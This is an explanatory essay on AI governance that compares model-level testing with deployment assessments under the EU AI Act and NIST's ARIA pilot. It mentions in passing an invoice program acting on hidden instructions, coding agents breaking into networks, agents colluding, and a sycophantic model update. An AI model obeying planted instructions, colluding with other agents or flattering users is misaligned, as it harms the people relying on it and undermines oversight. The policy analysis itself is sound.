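In defense of model-level testing, Shevlane and colleagues argued in 2023 that some capabilities are dangerous even in products that look harmless. This warning is right, but the danger still depends partly on the deployment. A model that can break into well-defended networks may be fairly safe in a program that only copies numbers from invoices, unless someone hides instructions in an invoice and the program can act on them.

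I think the best reason for keeping model-level tests is that published weights go through no deployment check. Anyone can download the model and use it in private, so the developer's last chance to assess the danger comes before release. The same is partly true of any deployment that an attacker controls, as in the espionage campaign with Claude Code.

The last argument is that separate assessments would duplicate work. If 100,000 companies each spent four person-weeks on an assessment, the total would be about 8,000 person-years, much of it spent measuring the same things about the same few models. A developer can measure a model's knowledge of nerve agents, for example, once for everyone.

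Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in effect, that developers have poor incentives to do this work, and they would rather have outsiders lead the testing. A developer that builds the best possible hacking system around its own model may find a danger it can't fix, and would then have to admit to knowingly selling a dangerous product. That is a good argument about who should test the model, but it doesn't show that every deployment needs its own test for the same capability.

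Which approach works better depends on the kind of harm.

For misuse that takes rare skill, testing the model works better than assessing each deployment, because attackers can choose which deployment to use. If a shop makes its chatbot perfectly secure, they will use another product. Neither approach helps much with misuse that takes ordinary skill, such as phishing. Testing the model shows only that it can write emails, and the shop's assessors never see where the emails are sent.

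For accidents, assessing each deployment is much better than testing the model alone. Narayanan and Kapoor could have made a stronger case for this. They say it makes sense to study models to understand the harm from relying on flawed medical advice, but in the medical trial the models did well alone and their users did badly. The one advantage of model-level testing for accidents is scale, since the developer can run far more tests than a retailer and can warn all its customers about a fault their deployments share.

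Both approaches can miss effects on society even when everyone carries them out correctly. Suppose ten employers screen job applicants with AI, and each system wrongly rejects 10% of good candidates. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good candidate is 1 in 10 billion. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same errors everywhere, the chance is 1 in 10. Each employer would measure a 10% error rate in both cases. Detecting the difference requires looking at the employers together, which neither the developer's tests nor the employers' assessments do.

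### How EU law divides the work

The EU's AI Act uses both approaches. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's voluntary code explains how providers can meet these duties. It singles out four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

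The EU AI Act regulates uses separately. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life, covering its intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. Under Article 27, some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. For example, a public authority that uses AI to decide who gets benefits has to describe how it will use the system, whom the system could harm and how it will respond if harm occurs.

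These two parts of the Act don't fit together perfectly. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's research service, Vanschoren (2025) points out that capability alone doesn't determine risk, since a less capable model can still be risky because of its tendencies, how it is deployed or how many people use it. The study proposes classifying models by their results on safety benchmarks as well as by their capabilities.

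The duties for models also apply much earlier than those for high-risk uses. Providers of general-purpose models have had to comply since August 2, 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law known as the Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed most duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the date for uses such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, it is now August 2, 2028. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the delay doesn't affect the duties for general-purpose models.

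The European Union said it delayed its requirements for high-risk uses mainly because technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were late. As a result, the EU will have had rules for testing models for 28 months before any of these requirements apply. Until then, regulators have to rely more on model-level tests, including for harms that those tests measure badly.

The Act would probably treat the three products in the example differently. The retailer mainly has to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. The symptom checker would be high-risk if medical device law, which already applies, requires an outside body to certify it. An ordinary coding agent isn't on the list of high-risk uses, although it has the most in common with the agents that broke into Hugging Face. For coding agents, the EU depends mainly on the model's provider.

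The Omnibus will also make the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of most systems built by a company in the same corporate group as the model's developer. National authorities remain responsible for most systems that other companies build. The AI Office can therefore examine both a developer's model and the developer's own chatbot, but a national authority examining the symptom checker will need information about a model that it doesn't supervise.

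In one area, the new law combines the two approaches. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and any system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images because its provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. These precautions can include refusal training, output filters and abuse detection. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a model can't tell whether the person in an image has consented. Under the law, a provider whose system is meant to make intimate images should have a reliable way to collect proof of consent outside the model.

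### Companies that change a model

A company can take on legal duties by modifying somebody else's model. Under a rough rule in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Its duties then cover only the modification.

Few companies will reach that level. For gpt-oss-120b, reaching it would take about 700,000 hours on an H100 chip, while Wei and colleagues substantially improved a hacking agent in only eight. The rule spares thousands of small companies from pointless paperwork and is fairly easy for regulators to check. But the amount of work a company puts in is a poor guide to how much more dangerous the model has become. Another study in the series that includes Vanschoren's report proposes looking at how much the model's behaviour has changed.

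Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that repurposes a general-purpose assistant as a high-risk system becomes the provider of that system, even if it has only written new instructions without changing the model. It then has to carry out the risk management itself, and for that it needs information from the model's developer.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. The Act's minimum list for this documentation includes intended tasks, acceptable uses, input formats and training data, but not detailed test results. Developers of models with systemic risk must include those results in the documentation they keep for the AI Office. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk don't have to inform other companies, so someone who downloads such a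 model may get very little documentation.

To reuse a developer's evidence safely, a company would need to know at least:

- the exact version of the model, and whether it had its usual safeguards during the test
- the tools, scaffold, instructions and token budget that the testers used
- which languages, users and lengths of conversation the tests covered
- the failures that testers found, how often they occurred and under what conditions
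- when the developer plans to change the model, and how to stay on the old version.

The last item is easy to overlook. If OpenAI had supplied its sycophantic update to the health company as a routine improvement, the company would have carefully assessed a model that its patients were no longer using. Customers also have to report new failures to the developer, because they will often see them first.

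Developers can reasonably withhold some details, since a full account of how testers got dangerous help from a model would be useful to attackers. They can still tell customers which hazards they tested for and under what conditions. Goemans, Altman and colleagues likewise want developers to explain the purpose and limits of their evaluations.

### Field tests in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's rules for high-risk AI. California and New York have passed laws on the strongest models, and Goemans, Altman and colleagues list these laws among the rules that focus on developers' decisions. For particular uses of AI, companies mostly face older laws on product liability, consumer protection and medical devices.

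Federal guidance focuses more on the deployment. In its voluntary framework for managing AI risk, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to state why they are building a system, whom it affects and which features of its setting matter.

NIST is also trying to measure what happens when people use AI products. Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three kinds of test. In model testing, an application answers a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary purpose and then fill in a questionnaire.

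Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report the results of a pilot that tested seven applications from five organisations on harmless stand-ins for more serious tasks. Discussing a television series without giving away the plot represented protecting private or dangerous information. Planning a meal around someone's dietary needs represented the risks of personalised advice, and planning a trip represented the risk of confident false statements.

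The table shows NIST's (2025) example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. The scores are comparable only within a row.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The fixed prompts made the travel and television applications look safer than they did in field testing, but made the meal planner look riskier. So a developer couldn't correct model-test results by adding a standard penalty. Users' opinions, which only the field-test scores include, don't explain this pattern. On the five questions that trained annotators answered for both kinds of test, the average risk was higher in the field for the travel application (2.13 against 0.72) and the television application (2.88 against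 2.29), but lower for the meal planner (2.84 against 6.30).

These figures are weak evidence. The fixed tests had only three to eight prompts per task, and some of the meal prompts were deliberately awkward, such as a request for hamburgers as raw as possible. Annotators also found the results hard to judge. In 111 of 741 judgments from an early round, they couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules. The field testers asked their own questions, but they were doing a task NIST had given them, so the tests only approximated real use.

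Users and annotators also assessed risk differently in field testing of the meal planner: the users' answers gave a risk score of 2.03, and the annotators' gave 3.56. People may not notice when a recipe contains something they should avoid, so an assessment can't rely on user satisfaction alone.

NIST has since turned to helping other organisations run their own tests. In August 2026 it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's goals. In September it posted a manual on its website for planning evaluations like the pilot. Both are voluntary, so an American health company could use them to assess its symptom checker thoroughly or ignore them.

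### Governing whole systems

Regulators can't examine every deployment closely, so they need a way to choose which ones to examine. Goemans, Altman and colleagues point out that most products built on general-purpose models, such as language-learning apps, don't make the models meaningfully more capable. They see little use in requiring the makers of such products to run the same tests as the model's developer. But if another company builds a coding agent that is much more capable than the model inside it, that company is in the best position to test and control the agent. Finding these few companies among thousands is difficult.

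Vanschoren suggests reserving the most expensive tests for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk fields. A similar rule could work for deployments. Companies might answer a short questionnaire about whether the system can act without a person's approval, whether an error could injure someone, and how many people will rely on it. The retailer would probably finish in an afternoon, while the other two companies would have to do a full assessment.

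Some problems are easier to control from outside a single model or product. Goemans, Altman and colleagues discuss several possibilities:

- Rules for agents could limit what each one may access, give it a traceable identity and set standards for how agents communicate. Testing agents in groups could also reveal collusion that tests of one agent miss.
- Rules for companies could require internal reporting channels, safety committees and clear responsibility for decisions. They do little about published weights, and they can turn into a paper exercise or favour large companies that can afford the staff.
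- Cloud companies could check who their customers are and look for signs of misuse. This would reach some people who run open models on rented computers.

Monitoring by cloud companies raises serious privacy problems and may miss dangerous use. The average cyberattack attempt in the AI Security Institute's tests cost far too little to attract a cloud company's attention.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues accept that many of these measures aren't ready, and that adopting them too early could produce an expensive patchwork. They would still rather prepare them now than wait for model-level testing to fail. They also recommend making society more resilient. For example, DNA manufacturers can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which helps whichever model the customer used, if any.

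Email scanners work the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor favour such defences but acknowledge that these impose a great cost on the rest of society, while developers profit from the beneficial uses of their models. They think developers should pay part of that cost but know of no legal tool that would make them.
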